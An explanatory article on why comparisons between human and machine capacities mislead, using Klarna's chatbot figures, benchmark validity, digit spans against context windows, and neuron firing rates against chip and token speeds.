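# Misleading comparisons between human and machine capacities

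## What a comparison between people and machines has to hold fixed

In a comparison between human and machine capacities, a writer sets a number for people beside a number for a machine and draws a conclusion from the gap. Companies use these comparisons to announce products, researchers use them to report progress in artificial intelligence (AI), and officials use them to judge how a new system might affect employment or public safety. One familiar comparison is between the seven or so digits a person can hold in mind and the million tokens (words or pieces of words) a language model can take in at once. Another is between a model's exam score and the scores of human candidates. Some of these comparisons are informative and some tell a reader almost nothing, and the reader can't tell which from the size of the numbers.

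In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its customer service chatbot was doing the equivalent work of 700 full-time staff, as Hogg (2024) reported in *Fortune*. The chatbot runs on OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI's customer story *Klarna* gives the figures behind the announcement. The chatbot handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Customers resolved their errands in under 2 minutes, down from 11. The last two figures lead to a very common kind of claim, that the AI is more than five times faster than a human agent. Such a claim has five parts: the quantity, the unit, the people, the conditions, and the conclusion that somebody draws.

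### The five parts of a claim

The Klarna claim is about the time a customer takes to get an errand resolved, which is easily confused with other quantities. A fall from 11 minutes to 2 is a fall of 82%, and in May 2025 a Klarna spokesperson gave the trade publication Customer Experience Dive the same percentage as an improvement in response times, which most readers would take to mean the wait for a reply. Neither resolution time nor response time is the time an agent spends working. If a full-time agent works 160 hours a month, 700 agents supply 6.7 million minutes, or just under three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations, far less than 11. Presumably the 11 minutes included queueing or pauses in which the agent was serving somebody else, or else the chatbot's conversations needed less work than the average one. The 11 minutes are a latency, the time one result takes to arrive,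 while the figure of 700 agents describes throughput, the amount of work finished per unit of time, and a large gain in one need not bring a similar gain in the other.

The quantity being measured can change the result of a comparison even when the tool and the people stay the same. The evaluation group METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers who used AI tools, and tried to measure how much more value they were creating rather than how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. The two measures can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. A researcher who builds an interactive dashboard with AI may finish many hours sooner than by hand, but gains little value if the dashboard was not worth building without AI.

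The Klarna claim uses the same unit, minutes, for people and machine, which is sound, but it also matters which people were measured. In an interview for CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said that Klarna employs no customer service agents of its own and buys the service from large outside providers. He said the company had needed about 3,000 agents on average and now needed a little more than 2,000. The human figure therefore describes these providers' agents, at whatever staffing level Klarna was paying for, and not human speed in general.

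The chatbot took two-thirds of the chats, yet 700 agents are only 23% of 3,000. Either the agents did much besides chat, or the chatbot handled the easier chats. There is some reason to suspect the second explanation. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that companies automate simple inquiries, such as how to reset a password, and leave more nuanced questions to human staff. If Klarna divided its inquiries this way, the 11 minutes were an average over easy and hard inquiries, while the 2 minutes came mostly from easy ones. Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied with the chatbot as with people and that repeat inquiries fell by 25%. These figures count against the idea that the chatbot was merely quick and careless, but easier inquiries would improve them too.

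Siemiatkowski concluded that Klarna needed 700 fewer agents and that policymakers should take note. By the third quarter of 2025, Klarna's figure had risen to 853 agents, and Fortune (2026) was still reporting 800 the following February. Yet in May 2025 the company had turned back to human representatives, and Siemiatkowski had said that customers should always be able to reach one. These developments are compatible, because handling as many simple chats as 853 agents is not the same as doing everything those agents can do. Klarna's accounts point to a real but much smaller gain. Customer Experience Dive reported that customer service and operations cost $50 million in the third quarter of 2025, up from $42 million a year earlier. This was a 19% rise, while active users grew by 32%, so the cost per user fell by roughly a tenth, which nobody could have inferred from the fivefold difference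 in minutes.

### Ratios with and without a common unit

Two quantities are commensurable when the same unit can measure both, so that a ratio or difference between them is meaningful. A mile and a kilometre are commensurable because both are lengths. Two miles are about 3.2 times as long as one kilometre, and this ratio is the same in feet or metres because the conversion factor multiplies both lengths and cancels. An hour and a kilometre are not commensurable, so it makes no sense to ask which is greater.

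Dividing a distance by a time gives a speed, so a journey of 100 kilometres in 2 hours has an average speed of 50 kilometres per hour. The mistake is to drop the units and report that the first number is "50 times more" than the second. In metres and minutes, the same journey gives 100,000 divided by 120, or about 833. The ratio of two measurements stays the same when the units change only if both are measured in the same unit.

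The official vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, treats quantities of the same kind as mutually comparable and gives length and mass as an example of quantities that are not (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, JCGM, entry *kind of quantity*). The entry also warns that quantities with the same dimension are not necessarily of the same kind. The turning force on a bolt and the energy in a battery have the same dimension, but by convention they are different kinds of quantity. This matters for AI because the difference is easiest to miss with counts, which have no visible unit. Seven digits and a million tokens are both counts, so dividing one by the other gives a number even if they are different kinds of quantity.

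Measurement still depends partly on convention. JCGM concedes that the division into kinds is to some extent arbitrary, and Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, point out that many scales rest on consensus. One of their examples is horsepower. James Watt adopted the term in the late eighteenth century to compare steam engines with draught horses, and the imperial version of the unit is the power that lifts 550 pounds by one foot in one second. The comparison worked because horses and engines did the same job, and the unit measured that job regardless of how the horse or engine was built. It was also narrow, since a ten-horsepower engine matches ten horses only at hauling. Romero and colleagues want a similar scale for mental abilities, on which each level stands for the share of the world's population that would succeed.

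### Baselines, percentiles and validity

Most comparisons of mental ability use benchmarks, which are standardized tests for AI systems. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) notes that benchmark makers present their tests as measures of anything from expertise in one field to "general intelligence". Understanding the results requires a few terms from psychology and testing.

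A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test the machine takes. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), for example, tests whether language models can build AI agents. For its human baseline, two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours and access to an AI coding assistant.

The reference group is the people against whom a score or percentile is calculated. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for tracking progress toward artificial general intelligence, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

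A percentile gives the percentage of the reference group that a score beats, so a runner at the 90th percentile of a town's adults might be at the 20th percentile of its running club. As a measure of ability, a percentile is also ordinal. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) has a separate class for ordinal properties, which can be put in order but have no defined differences or ratios. A candidate at the 90th percentile has outscored twice as many people as a candidate at the 45th, but is not necessarily twice as able. The gap in ability between them may not even equal the gap between the 45th percentile and the bottom.

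Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, recalls a system that classified photographs of skin cancers successfully, but partly by detecting whether the picture contained a ruler, which was less common in pictures of harmless growths, so its score did not measure diagnostic ability alone. Mitchell was replying to a headline in the journal *Nature*, and her main point is that a system that beats people on a benchmark with "reading comprehension" in its name does not necessarily beat them at reading comprehension.

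Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score predicts later performance. A typing test has predictive validity for a transcription job if faster typists turn out to be better transcribers. A test can have predictive validity for people but not for machines, and Mitchell lists this among the reasons benchmark results mislead. A person who passes a hard written exam can usually do much that the exam didn't test, such as remember last week's instructions or notice that a question is odd. Employers rely on these other abilities without thinking about it, but for a machine, somebody has to check whether they are present. Burnell and colleagues therefore insist that cognitive tests cannot replace trials of a system in the workflow where it will be used.

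### Two kinds of fault

In their abstract, Romero and colleagues give two ways that talk of "human level" can mislead. The scores may not be comparable, or the human baseline may come from a narrow population. These two categories, if broadened slightly, cover most of the well-known bad comparisons.

Some comparisons lack a common unit. Examples include comparing the digits in a person's memory with the tokens in a model's input, the firing rate of a neuron with the clock speed of a chip, and the number of connections in a brain with the number of adjustable values in a model. Better testing would not fix these comparisons, because they were made without any test. The only way to fix them is Watt's method of finding a job that both can do and measuring that job.

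In other comparisons, people and machines take the same test, usually an exam, a question-answering benchmark or a professional task, but they take it under different conditions, or the wrong people take it. A correct answer counts the same for both, so the problem lies in how the answers were produced. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) borrows a distinction from the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone between performance, what a subject does on a given occasion, and competence, what the subject is able to do. Presenting a task differently to people and machines can change performance without changing competence. Burnell and colleagues therefore ask for the same instructions, worked examples, response format and access to tools on both sides. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), written for tests of chemical and biological capability, calls on developers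 to disclose who the human participants were and how their test differed from the machine's.

A comparison without a common unit cannot show who is ahead, but an unequal test still may, if it is known which side the test favored. If the people had every advantage and lost anyway, the machine's lead is all the more convincing. It therefore makes sense to check for a common unit first, and to ask about the people and conditions only if there is one.

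### Why the comparisons persist

People have good reasons to keep making these comparisons. A score of 85% on an unfamiliar benchmark means nothing to most readers, but everybody has some idea of what a competent adult can do in an afternoon. Romero and colleagues call comparison with humans critical for determining when AI can automate human tasks and for informing policymakers and the public about risks. Both automation and risk are defined partly by what people can do. Automating a task means having a machine do what a person did, well enough and cheaply enough, and much of the worry about dangerous knowledge concerns what somebody could do with a machine's help but not alone. Even the field's goal is described in human terms. Burnell and colleagues recount that Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper, the first to use the phrase "artificial general intelligence", applied it to systems that "rival or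 surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Complexity and speed are two of the hardest quantities to measure in a unit common to people and machines.

Comparing people and machines can be useful because what is hard for one is at least partly related to what is hard for the other. Romero and colleagues cite work in which human and machine errors rise together once researchers find a good measure of difficulty, and in *AppSci-Bench* people's scores and the agent's had a correlation of about 0.81 across tasks. How much we can learn about machine performance from human performance depends on the task, and a correlation across tasks doesn't show whether people or machines are better at any one of them.

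These faults can favour either people or machines. At Klarna, a stream of easy questions would have made the machine look better than it was. The comparison in *AppSci-Bench* may well favour the people. The agent trailed the stronger of the two human attempts on most tasks, but the people had help from an assistant running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agent, so the result is no evidence that unaided people would have beaten it. Access to tools often skews comparisons in either direction. Psychologists usually restrict tools when they test people, which understates what the same people do at a desk with a computer. Testing a bare model understates what a deployed system does with search and software attached, so Burnell and colleagues prefer to evaluate the system as a whole. The choice of people matters just as much. Romero and colleagues complain that AI researchers often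 use whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students and collaborators. Such a group will probably outscore the general population on an academic test, so a machine that scores below it may still do better than most adults.

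## Digit spans and context windows

A language model's context window is the largest amount of text, counted in tokens, that it can take into account at once. The user's question, any attached documents and the model's own earlier replies all have to fit inside it. IBM's *What is a context window?* lists 4,096 tokens for the model behind the first ChatGPT in 2022 and 2 million for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024. It also describes the window as "the equivalent of its working memory". If that is right and a person's working memory holds about seven items, Gemini's is more than 100,000 times larger.

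### What a digit span measures

Working memory is the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information for a few seconds. Psychologists often measure it with a digit span test. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave the test to 50 people recruited online. Digits appeared on a screen one at a time and vanished, and the participant then typed them in order. The strings grew longer until the participant failed twice at the same length, and the score was the longest length at which the participant typed both strings correctly. The average score was 6.88, close to the seven in the title of George Miller's 1956 paper on the subject, "The magical number seven, plus or minus two".

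Miller's seven is a count of items, not an amount of information. He reported that people could repeat about nine binary digits or about five short English words, although five words carry far more information than nine binary digits. He concluded that the limit applies to chunks, which are groups a person treats as one unit because they are familiar. The letters F, B and I are one chunk to most Americans and three to someone who has never heard of the agency. In a 2001 review, Nelson Cowan lowered the figure to about four chunks when people can neither rehearse the list nor group its items. On Cowan's account, people reach seven digits partly by combining some of them.

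Both numbers measure how much a person can remember once the information is gone. Testers remove the digits because a participant who could still see them would only be copying.

### How a model uses its window

Nearly all language models are transformers, and in a transformer all the text in the window stays available. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) describes how the model reads that text through a procedure called attention. For each new token it writes, the model gives every earlier token a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of what those positions contain. If the scores are s₁ to sₙ, the weight of token i is e^(sᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(s₁) to e^(sₙ). The model does this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads.

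A model repeating a phone number is more like a person copying it from a sheet of paper than a person who has just heard it. People can copy 50 digits from paper, or 5,000 if they are patient enough.

The formula also shows why a model may not use all of a large window well. Because the weights add up to one, giving more weight to one token leaves less for the others. Suppose that the one relevant token scores 10 points higher than all the others, which are tied. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, the relevant token gets 99.5% of the weight when there are 100 others, but only about 2% when there are a million. This is only an illustration, since real models have many heads and can learn to separate the scores more sharply, but it shows why the size of the window is only an upper limit on how much text a model can use.

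### Dividing a million by seven

Dividing a context window of one million tokens by Miller's seven items gives a ratio of about 143,000. With Cowan's four chunks, the ratio is 250,000. IBM estimates 1.5 tokens per English word, so a million tokens are about 667,000 words, which lowers the ratio to Miller's seven to about 95,000. The ratio also depends on the language, since IBM cites a sentence that needed over seven times as many tokens in Telugu as in English, even though the Telugu version had fewer characters.

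Digits and tokens can both be measured in bits, but this doesn't give a stable ratio between them because, as Miller argued, human span is not a fixed number of bits. Seven digits carry about 23 bits. A million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 carry at most 16.6 million, about 714,000 times as many. Five words drawn from a list of 1,000 carry about 50 bits, so measuring human span in words instead of digits would cut the ratio by more than half.

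Even if digit spans and context windows were measured in the same unit, they would describe different things. A digit span is how much a person retains once the material is gone, while a context window is how much text a model accepts. The stack of paper that fits on a desk is a better human counterpart to the context window. People at work also rely on files, notes and long-term memory. A lawyer who can hold four chunks in mind can still handle a case with thousands of pages of evidence, because very little of the case has to be in working memory at any moment.

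The analogy is partly sound, because working memory and the context window both limit what can influence the next step. When a conversation outgrows the window, it has to be cut or summarized. But models can also work from notes. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports experiments in which models kept their contexts short through frequent compaction, replacing the history so far with a shorter version. The leading models lost little or no accuracy on a broad range of long tasks. On long software engineering tasks, performance held up even when the models took at most one action per context. If these results hold, window size is a poor guide to how long a job a model can do, just as digit span is a poor guide to how long a case the lawyer can handle.

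### The psychologists' tests, given to models

In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2026), de Langis, Park and colleagues gave models tests that psychologists use on people. They used six open models, which anybody can download. These were two sizes each of Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2, with between 7 and 72 billion parameters. Because a model's answers can change with the wording of the instructions, they wrote 30 versions of each prompt. They did not test any people themselves. The human figures are rough estimates from earlier publications, and the one for reversing digits comes from a study of elderly adults.

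| Test | Six models, accuracy | People, approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits | 99–100% | 0% (typical span 7) |
| Repeat 15 digits in reverse | 0–83% | 0% (typical span 5) |
| Remember numbers while checking sums | 92–99% | 53% |
| Remember words while judging sentences | 66–98% | 48% |
| 1-back | 76–99% | 98% |
| 2-back | 68–89% | 91% |
| 3-back | 67–85% | 75% |
| Flanker task, conflicting letters | 40–60% | 93–96% |
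| Wisconsin Card Sorting Task | 12–32% | 70–80% |

The first row is unsurprising because repeating 50 digits is just copying. Reversing 15 digits also works from visible text and adds one simple operation, yet the smaller Qwen2 model failed every time, while the larger Llama model succeeded 83% of the time. In the n-back test, the participant sees a series of letters and decides whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. The models scored near the human level on this test, though most were somewhat below it at 2-back.

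The last two rows cover tasks that test other abilities. In the flanker task, the participant responds to the middle letter of a string and ignores its neighbors, which sometimes call for a different response. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the participant uses feedback of "right" or "wrong" to work out whether to match cards by color, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Given the same instructions as people, the models did no better at card sorting than picking one of the three rules at random, which would score about 33%. Giving them an explicit strategy raised the best score to 52%. Models that write out their reasoning before answering did much better on the flanker task. A reasoning version of the small Llama model got 91% of the conflicting strings right, up from 47%, but its card sorting did not improve.

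All six models date from 2024, and newer ones have beaten some of their scores. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, among others. GPT-5.4 reversed strings of 20 digits, the highest score in the study, while people averaged 5.90. On n-back, GPT-5.4 answered 93% of the items correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 98%, against 87% for people. Wang and colleagues did not test card sorting, so the table's low scores on that task may no longer hold for the best models. Many smaller models still have trouble with reversal. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open models and found that they recalled nine digits forward far better than people (75% against 33%) but three digits backward much worse (61% against 96%). Hou, Jiang and colleagues caution that none of these scores estimates a capacity, because the digits stayed visible to the models.

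In Gong's n-back study of 15 open models, most mistakes came from near misses, where a letter repeated one place too early or too late. At 2-back, the typical model wrongly reported a match for 79% of near misses, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters. People are prone to the same mistake, but the models had not run out of room as people do. Gong trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, and it could tell true matches from near misses almost perfectly, even in most of the cases where the model itself answered wrongly. The models had the letter and its position available but failed to use them, so a human-like n-back score does not show that a model has a human-sized memory store.

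### What a span predicts

Psychologists care about digit span and similar tests largely because scores correlate with other abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems. De Langis and colleagues found no such pattern in their models, which had large spans but did poorly at card sorting. With only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual level, so this is weak evidence.

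The larger sample in *CogBattery* supports the same conclusion, though not decisively. Digit span and n-back had a correlation of 0.32 among 345 people and only 0.08 among the 54 models. But when Hou and colleagues compared how tightly related tests cluster in people and in models overall, the difference was within the margin of error. The models' scores on all 13 tests also shared a substantial common component, which was higher in larger models. So the models do differ in something like general ability, but digit span is a poor measure of it, and exam scores may be too.

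### The opposite error

Some writers make the opposite mistake of assuming that a model makes perfect use of whatever is in its context window. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, 2025), for example, contrasts the human limit of seven items with "perfect recall within context". The near-perfect scores on 50 digits make that assumption easy to believe.

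However, models can fail even at copying text that fits well within their context windows. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce strings of 128 to about 4,000 symbols, each made up of only two symbols, such as zeros and ones. All three models failed on a substantial share, and accuracy on the longer strings often fell well below 50%. Wen and colleagues deliberately chose repetitive strings, and the models made more errors when there was more repetition. They think models find their place partly by looking for the last few symbols they wrote and copying whatever came next, which goes wrong when the same few symbols occur in many places. This would also explain why models' digit spans look so good, since a random string of 50 digits has only about a one in ten chance of containing the same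 group of four digits twice.

Most practical work needs more than copying. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) separates three uses of a long text: recall, where the text states the answer; state tracking, where the model follows a series of changes, such as balls moving as somebody swaps the cups; and pattern learning, where the model predicts something from many examples, such as a chess player's next move. The paper tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. At the longest length, leading models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 scored close to full marks on recall. Yet on three of the state-tracking tasks, the leading models often did no better than naive strategies such as guessing. As inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, some models lost as much as 80% of their score on the state-tracking and pattern-learning tasks.

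Other papers from 2026 also found that long inputs still cause trouble. In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 lost accuracy on inputs beyond 16,000 tokens and made least use of evidence near the middle of the text, a weakness already reported in 2023. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on inputs of 128,000 tokens and more. Many models handled the easier versions of the tasks well, but scores collapsed as the questions got harder, so length alone was not the obstacle. The worst results are in *Staying on Task* (2026), in which seven open models processed documents of about 65,000 tokens and wrote outputs nearly as long. The best model completed 17% of the documents without an error, and four models completed none. The test was severe because a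 single wrong item made a document count as a failure, and the models were told not to reason before answering.

None of this shows that people would do better. Yen and colleagues remark that a person with enough time could solve all the state-tracking tasks perfectly, but they did not test anybody, and their hypothetical person presumably has a pencil and many hours. The models were told not to rely on code, which could easily track the swapped cups, and those that reason before answering got about 16,000 tokens to do so, even when the input was 512,000 tokens long. These restrictions made sense because many real records are too messy for a simple program. But comparing restricted models with an imaginary, unrestricted person makes people look better than they should, just as comparing a digit span with a context window does for machines.

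### The same documents on both sides

Wang and colleagues' results show the effect of taking the text away. Their participants had three minutes to read a passage of about 600 words, then answered 10 questions without it and got 7.1 right on average. GPT-5.4 kept the passage and got all 10. In another condition, the models had to store notes in four slots, a limit based on Cowan's four chunks, and answer from the notes alone. Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 10 and GPT-5.4 scored 9.5, but some models fell below the human average, including Llama 3.3 70B, which dropped from 10 to 4.9. The prompt told the models to imitate human limits, so these scores probably understate what they could do from notes.

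For judging work, it makes more sense to let both the person and the model consult the text throughout. A fair test would give them the same documents and search tool, and give the person somewhere to take notes. Both would answer the same questions, and graders would mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. Some answers should be found in a single sentence, while others should depend on a long series of changes, because the results in *LEAPS* suggest that a model's score on the first kind of question does little to predict its score on the second.

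The person's accuracy would depend on the time limit. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, a million tokens of English take about 46 hours to read. A person with one hour would depend almost entirely on the search tool, while a person with two weeks could read everything and recheck the difficult parts. It would be best to report accuracy at several time limits, along with how long the model took. The model's real advantage is probably its reading time, which, unlike the ratio of tokens to digits, can be measured in hours for both the person and the model.

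## Neuron firing rates, chip clock speeds and speed of thought

A language model can read a long document much faster than a person, and some writers expect machines to gain a similar or much larger speed advantage in thinking generally. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book arguing that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everybody, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base this expectation on hardware speeds. Transistors, the tiny switches in a computer chip, can operate billions of times a second, while even an unusually fast neuron fires only about a hundred times a second. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a machine might need 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one spike, the brief electrical pulse a neuron sends when it fires. They conclude that a machine could still emulate human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster than a human. At that rate,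 a year of human thought would take a machine about 53 minutes.

### The arithmetic and its premises

A billion switches per second divided by a hundred spikes per second gives 10 million, and the allowance of 1,000 operations per spike reduces this to 10,000. The ratio of the two rates is the same in any unit of time, but how much gets done also depends on what each event accomplishes. A car engine at 3,000 turns a minute turns 40 times as often as a cyclist's pedals at 75, but the car is not going 40 times as fast, because the gears determine how far each turn carries the vehicle. Similarly, the allowance of 1,000 operations is a guess at how much a spike accomplishes compared with a switch.

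For the argument to work, the 1,000 must refer to steps that have to happen one after another. In that sense the guess may be too high, because the transistors in a multiplier work in parallel and a multiplication takes only a few clock cycles. As a count of individual transistors switching, the guess would be far too low, since a circuit that multiplies two numbers contains thousands of them.

A machine that runs 10,000 times faster than the brain also needs an enormous number of circuits. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, all working at once. A single circuit that spent 1,000 clock ticks on each neuron, at a billion ticks per second, would need about a day to work through one round of spikes, which the brain completes in a hundredth of a second. The machine can reach that speed only if it has roughly one circuit per neuron and can get data to all of them in time. Somebody must also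 know what the circuits should compute, and the method must not need many more sequential steps than the brain's.

The argument is still partly right. A person can respond to an event in about 300 milliseconds, which at 100 spikes per second is enough time for a chain of about 30 spikes. The brain must therefore do many things in parallel and use few consecutive steps. An equally parallel machine could probably run through 30 steps very quickly.

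### From clock ticks to tokens

Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), which appeared before the book, objects to an older form of the argument that compared the two frequencies directly. It starts with the graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models. A GPU's clock ticks about once a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), but nothing useful finishes in one tick. On Nvidia's A100, fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest, 200 to 350.

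The basic operation of a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Because of these and other delays, an A100 needs at least 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second), or over 6,000 ticks, for any matrix multiplication. A multiplication big enough to use the whole chip takes about 100 microseconds, or 141,000 ticks.

A large model passes its input through about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that depend on the previous result. That makes 200 multiplications in a row, which take 20 milliseconds at 100 microseconds each. Each pass produces one token, and the model needs that token before it can start on the next, so it can write at most 50 tokens per second.

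Erdil describes 50 tokens per second as "not too far from human reading speed", which understates the machine's speed. At 1.5 tokens per word, that rate is 2,000 words a minute, more than eight times a typical reading speed. In a reply to a reader, Erdil used a lower conversion of about 20 words per second and compared it with a fast typist's one word per second. By that estimate, the machine produced text about 20 times faster than the typist, well above parity but far below 10,000 times faster.

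The calculation is also more compatible with the book's argument than it may seem. If one multiplication in the network did the same job as one round of spikes in the brain, the GPU would be 100 times faster, taking 100 microseconds for a step that takes the brain 10,000 microseconds. Nobody knows whether the two steps are equivalent, so the 100-fold figure is no firmer than the 10,000-fold one.

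### One user or many

Erdil's limit is on latency, so it applies only to tokens that depend on one another. In the same 20 milliseconds, the GPU can also compute the next token for many other users, which raises throughput but doesn't give anyone an answer sooner.

The industry body MLCommons now publishes charts, in *MLPerf Endpoints*, that plot a system's total tokens per second against the tokens per second each user receives. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites two results from November 2026 for the same type of Nvidia system. With 1,536 requests running at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, but each user got only 31.9, and one request in ten waited more than 9 seconds for its first token. With five requests, the total fell to 804 tokens per second while each user got 160.9, so an advertiser could truthfully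 quote any of four speeds for the same type of system.

Comparisons with people can mislead when they use the combined speed of many chips. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* reports a total of 2.49 million tokens per second from 288 GPUs. Matching this would take about 1.7 million typists each writing a word a second, but the GPUs would not finish a single piece of writing 1.7 million times sooner than one typist. The total is the right number for a task like translating a million separate letters, while the speed of a single stream matters far more for a long proof in which every step builds on the one before.

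### How fast models write in 2026

The fastest systems run large models at 15 to 20 times Erdil's figure of 50 tokens per second. In August 2026 Cerebras, which makes unusually large AI chips, began running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, according to *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026). In November a single session of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 848 on a rack of Nvidia GPUs, up from 596 about a month earlier, according to *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro Just Hit 1,000 Tokens Per Second!* (Gizchina, 2026) reports that Xiaomi passed 1,000 with a trillion-parameter model on a standard server with eight GPUs. That is presumably the speed of a single stream, since 1,000 tokens per second would be an unremarkable total for eight modern GPUs.

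The record for one user is over 17,000 tokens per second, or 340 times Erdil's figure, set by a chip from the startup Taalas. The chip has one model built into its circuits and can run no other, according to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026). That model, Llama 3.1 8B, is a small one from 2024 with only 32 layers. Erdil's method would give it about 156 tokens per second, so a fairer multiple is about 110. For the much larger DeepSeek R1, Taalas gives a figure of about 12,000 tokens per second, but The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* lists it as a simulation.

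Ordinary service is much slower. Er writes that GPT-5.6 Sol in its fast mode runs 11 times faster than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which puts Fable 5 at roughly 68 tokens per second. Erdil's estimate of 50 tokens per second was therefore a good guide to the speed customers would usually get, even two years later, but it was far below what was possible.

The calculation did not give a true limit because it assumed that each multiplication had to use a GPU efficiently and that each pass produced only one token. Jacob Steinhardt's *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (2022) had already shown how to relax the first assumption by cutting each matrix into blocks that go to different GPUs. If a GPU performs C operations and reads M bytes from memory per second, one multiplication takes at least 54C²/M³ seconds, provided that the network between the GPUs is fast enough. For A100s, this is 0.7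 microseconds. Allowing for slower networks, idle time and delays, Steinhardt expected 4 to 5 microseconds in practice. A model with 160 multiplications in a row would then take about 0.7 milliseconds per token and write about 1,400 tokens per second. This would require a cluster of 512 to 2,048 GPUs.

*Predict before you read* describes speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts the next several tokens and a large model checks them all in a single pass. When the draft is right, the large model produces several tokens in the time it would normally take to produce one.

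### What hardware permits

Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about what a machine could do, and the speed of a chatbot on 2020s GPUs is only indirect evidence about that. Several commenters on Erdil's post made this point. One agreed that it makes little sense to say today's models think many orders of magnitude faster than people, because the two are not doing the same thing, but still expected future systems to do a company founder's work 10 to 100 times faster, except when they had to wait for somebody.

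Another reader imagined a machine with a separate multiplier for every connection in its network, just as the brain has a separate synapse for each connection. A network with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times as many multipliers as one Nvidia H100 GPU has, and the reader thought it could run about a million times faster than a brain. Erdil replied that signals would need time to cross so much silicon. A chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers would cover about two square kilometers, and the speed of light would limit its clock to about 300,000 ticks a second. The reader proposed spreading the work over many smaller chips, but Erdil suspected that the delay per token would be much the same. Even 300,000 ticks a second is 3,000 times the firing rate of a fast neuron, so the disagreement is about how large the machine's lead could be.

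Power density is another reason to expect that silicon, if it could run the brain's computations, could run them faster than the brain does. A desktop processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimeter and the brain about 0.01, a 100,000-fold difference. Chip designers usually get higher speeds by putting more power through the same volume, so one reader argued that the speedup could be large. This is a fair reason to expect room for extra speed, but the 100,000 does not measure how much. If silicon needed 1,000 times as much energy as the brain for the same step, only a factor of 100 would be left.

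Engineers can also trade throughput for speed on existing chips. Suppose an engineer halves the sides of each GPU's block of the matrix and halves the number of inputs it handles together. Each GPU then has an eighth of the work but runs at half its former efficiency on the smaller pieces, so it finishes in a quarter of the time. In general, cutting throughput by a factor of k makes each stream k² times faster, until network delays limit the gain.

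Steinhardt's *What will GPT 2030 look like* (2023) gave a median forecast that models in 2030 would process words five times as fast as people, with a middle range from half human speed to 20 times. Cutting throughput to a fifth would raise the median to 125 times. The forecast assumed that people think at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute. By that measure, Fable 5, at 68 tokens per second, is already about 8 times as fast as a person, and GPT-5.6 Sol, at 750, is 90 times as fast.

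The human speed in that ratio is much less certain than the machine speed. The figure of 380 words a minute comes from research on inner speech, which tends to be fragmentary. Expanding the fragments into full sentences gives about 4,200 words a minute, which would put the model at less than half human speed instead of five times human speed. Steinhardt also acknowledged that a model's words are not equivalent to a person's. A model may be writing code, which people produce slowly, or using 200 words where a person would think 20.

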